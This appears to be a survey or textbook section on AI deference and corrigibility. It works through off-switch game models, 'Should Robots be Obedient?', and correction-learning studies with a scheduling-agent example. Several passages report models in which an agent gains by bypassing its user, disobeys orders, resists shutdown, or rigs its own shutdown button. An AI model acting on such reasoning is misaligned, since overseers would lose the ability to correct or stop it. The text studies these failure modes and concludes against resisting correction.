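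Suppose the scheduling agent is about to send forty people a reminder. The reminder is worth 10 to the user if it is welcome and −30 if it is not, and sending nothing is worth 0.

| Agent's probability that the reminder is unwelcome | Send at once | Wait for a user who never errs | Wait for a user who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.39 |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

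If the user never errs, an agent does at least as well by waiting for the user's decision as by sending a reminder immediately, because the user blocks only unwelcome reminders. The benefit of waiting shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that the reminder is welcome, and disappears when the agent is certain. If the user sometimes errs, an agent that sees a 1% risk that the reminder is unwelcome expects to do better by bypassing the user.

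For a robot whose belief about the value of an action follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to wait:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that belief, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. E[π′] measures how much more likely the human is to approve an action as its value rises. The robot defers when it is uncertain and the human's decisions reflect what is good for the human. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger an off switch, because a toddler's decisions don't reliably reflect what is good for the toddler. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions about distributions typically unrealistic and extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error.

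Designers cannot simply make the agent more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty makes the robot less useful, and that its usefulness drops more sharply when it has more options.

They also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. AI safety researchers call this general problem the problem of fully updated deference. The agent defers because the human knows something that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can from watching people, it no longer has that reason to defer and will attribute any remaining disagreement to human error. An agent that foresees this may avoid being switched off even before it has finished learning. That would be harmless if it were sure to learn the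 right goals, but a flaw in how it learns would leave it confident in the wrong goals and resistant to correction.

Private knowledge can also weaken deference, even between a perfectly rational human and an agent that shares the human's goals. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the agent knows which version its code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

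| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks permission without describing the code, the user should agree only when they have version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The agent does better to run version 1.0 code without asking and ask only about version 2.0 code, which averages 1.75. But if it can say which code it has, the user approves only code that matches their version, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when the agent can communicate everything it has observed, it loses nothing by leaving the decision to the human. Partial communication is less reliable and can even make the best policy less deferential. For the scheduling agent, this is a good argument for showing the user the invitation before deciding anything for them.

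### When disobedience pays

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models the reward a robot may forgo by obeying. In the model, a human who knows their own preferences gives a robot an order at each step, but sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot tries to infer the preferences from the orders, and may then obey or do something else. Its obedience is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects compared with always obeying.

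If the robot's model of the human is right, the best policy does at least as well on average as blind obedience, and does better unless the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are actually best.

The result depends heavily on the agent's model of the user's preferences. Suppose the scheduling agent thinks users choose rooms only by price and distance, and room B is exactly midway between A and C on both. No way of weighting the two makes B the single best choice. If the user asks for B because it is the only quiet room, an agent that acts on its estimate of the user's preferences will book A or C, even if the user repeats the request.

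In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots missing such a feature obeyed less than they should and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but eventually gained the full advantage over blind obedience. Milli and colleagues therefore propose that a robot obey its first ten orders while calculating how often it would have obeyed if each had been the first. With the right features and a suitable method of inference, it should nearly always have obeyed. If not, it probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually judge which orders to follow, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

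### Good corrections that look like noise

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) studied the same failure in a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. The robot assumes that the probability of a push u is proportional to exp(−βC(u)), where C is the cost of the resulting movement under a hypothesis about what the person wants. A high β means the person reliably chooses low-cost movements, and β = 0 means they push at random.

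Earlier methods fix β in advance. If a person pushes the arm to keep a mug upright and the robot's model includes only distance from the table, the robot treats the push as evidence about the preferred distance and learns something false. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β together with the person's wishes. When no hypothesis explains the push, the estimate of β is low for all of them and the robot learns little. In a study with 12 participants, this method significantly reduced errors when people corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, and made no significant difference when the model included the feature.

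A low β does not show that the person was careless. It may result from a missing feature or a wrong model of how people choose, and the method cannot distinguish between the two. The method can also fail to detect the problem. When people guided the arm away from their bodies, some of their movements happened to avoid a laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop.

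Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with a person should stop and ask about a correction it can't explain. If the robot is carrying out a task for the person, they say, it may be appropriate to discard the correction and carry on. Milli and colleagues would have the robot obey. Much of the conflict goes away if the agent separates what a correction implies about the person's wishes from the instruction itself. The scheduling agent can sensibly book room B today without drawing any conclusion about how the user weighs price against distance. If it ignored the request too, the user would be left with a noisy room.

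Later work confirms that the model of the human matters a great deal. Milli and colleagues had found that misjudging how noisy people are need not change what a robot does, given the right method of inference, but misjudging the kind of mistake people make is worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that wrongly treating people's irrationality, for instance planning only a few steps ahead, as random noise harms inference far more than the irrationality itself. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny error in the model can in the worst case produce an arbitrarily large error about what people want, though under reasonable assumptions the error about what people want grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

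*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions the assumptions that people step in only when a robot is about to make a mistake and that they can accurately predict when a correction is needed. If they can't, an agent should not take a user's silence as approval. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses 876 corrections from real users and finds that a robot can learn from them without treating them as optimal behavior.

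### Whether low credibility can justify resistance

The arguments for deference so far all depend on the agent's own estimates. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) want a more reliable basis for it. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and preserves their ability to correct it and any systems it builds. On this view, a correction's low credibility does not justify resisting it, because an agent with faulty goals would find any attempt to fix them misguided. The reasoning is circular in the same way as when an agent distrusts a user because of the very belief the user is correcting.

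"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) argues that making an agent uncertain about its goals does not ensure that it accepts correction. In the paper's example, programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and expect to steer it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, but still resists being switched off.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which an agent has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function, and the error leads to a loss of 50 half the time. The expected loss is 2.5, which is more than the maximum possible gain of 2. A shutdown command does not help if the agent decides whether to obey, because the faulty version calculates no benefit from obeying. If the designers hard-code obedience, the expected result becomes +0.9, at least until the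 agent finds a way to avoid situations where the command works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something like one small verified module, not on the agent's whole model of human values being right.

Building the motive into the agent's goals is difficult. Soares and colleagues examine a scheme that compensates the agent for shutdown with exactly the utility it would otherwise expect. The agent then shuts down on command and will spend no resources to prevent the command. But it will also spend no resources to make the machines it builds obey, and it plans as if nobody will ever press the shutdown button. If it is offered a gamble worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails, it prefers to build an arm that presses its own button on tails, because it then values the gamble at 10 instead of 5. Soares and colleagues left the problem open. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*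 (2025) proves that a small set of utilities guarantees corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game, but designers still have to give the agent those utilities.

However, Milli and colleagues point out that a car should let its owner take over in the snow but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. This example, like the toddler's, is mainly about who has the right to give instructions. The scheduling agent may likewise ignore an impostor, who has no such right.

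A correction from an authorized person who is mistaken is a harder case. The agent can decline to do something, but it should not resist being stopped. If the organizer tells it to send no more reminders, it should stop, even if it thinks the reminders are useful. If the organizer tells it to delete the whole team's calendar, it can decline and explain why, and the organizer can still delete the calendar or replace the agent. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar position for Anthropic's Claude models. It favors raising concerns or declining over drastic unilateral action, partly because a model often has limited context and may be the target of deception. It also accepts that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight even to prevent someone else's bioweapons attack.

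A rule against resisting correction will sometimes give the wrong result. It is still the better choice as long as nobody can tell, without relying on the agent's own judgment, when the agent's confidence that it should resist is justified.

### Revising norms and preferences

Alchourrón came to belief change through the repeal of legal norms, yet several AGM rules suit norms and wishes badly.

In belief revision theory, a belief set contains every logical consequence of its members. "The room is cancelled" implies "The room is cancelled or the calendar is deleted", which is harmless as a belief. But if the agent treated every consequence of an instruction as a further instruction, "Cancel the room" would yield "Cancel the room or delete the calendar", which it could satisfy by deleting the calendar. It should instead store instructions as a base, a set that needn't include its consequences,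 and carry out what the user asked for.

Requiring consistency is too strict for wishes. A user can want both the largest room and the cheapest one without being wrong, even if they are different rooms. AGM revision would remove one of these wishes. The agent should instead keep both and choose between them for this booking, because one room may satisfy both next week.

The success postulate suits statements about the speaker's own wishes better than reports about the world, but an instruction also requires that the speaker have the right to give it. If Ana says she wants Monday and Ben says he wants Tuesday, the agent can believe both without contradiction. It has no beliefs to revise, but it still needs a rule for whose wish prevails, and no postulate about belief provides one.

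The agent also needs a preference ordering, separate from its plausibility ordering, that ranks worlds by how much the user wants them. Learning that a Monday meeting is unlikely should not make it less desirable. AGM's plausibility ordering compares every pair of worlds, but the agent can't assume that the preference ordering does too. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for allowing some pairs to go unranked. Suppose a user cannot choose between a quiet room far away and a noisy one nearby. If the two were tied, free coffee in the noisy room would make the user prefer it. Often the user still can't choose, but an agent that had recorded a tie would book the noisy room without asking.
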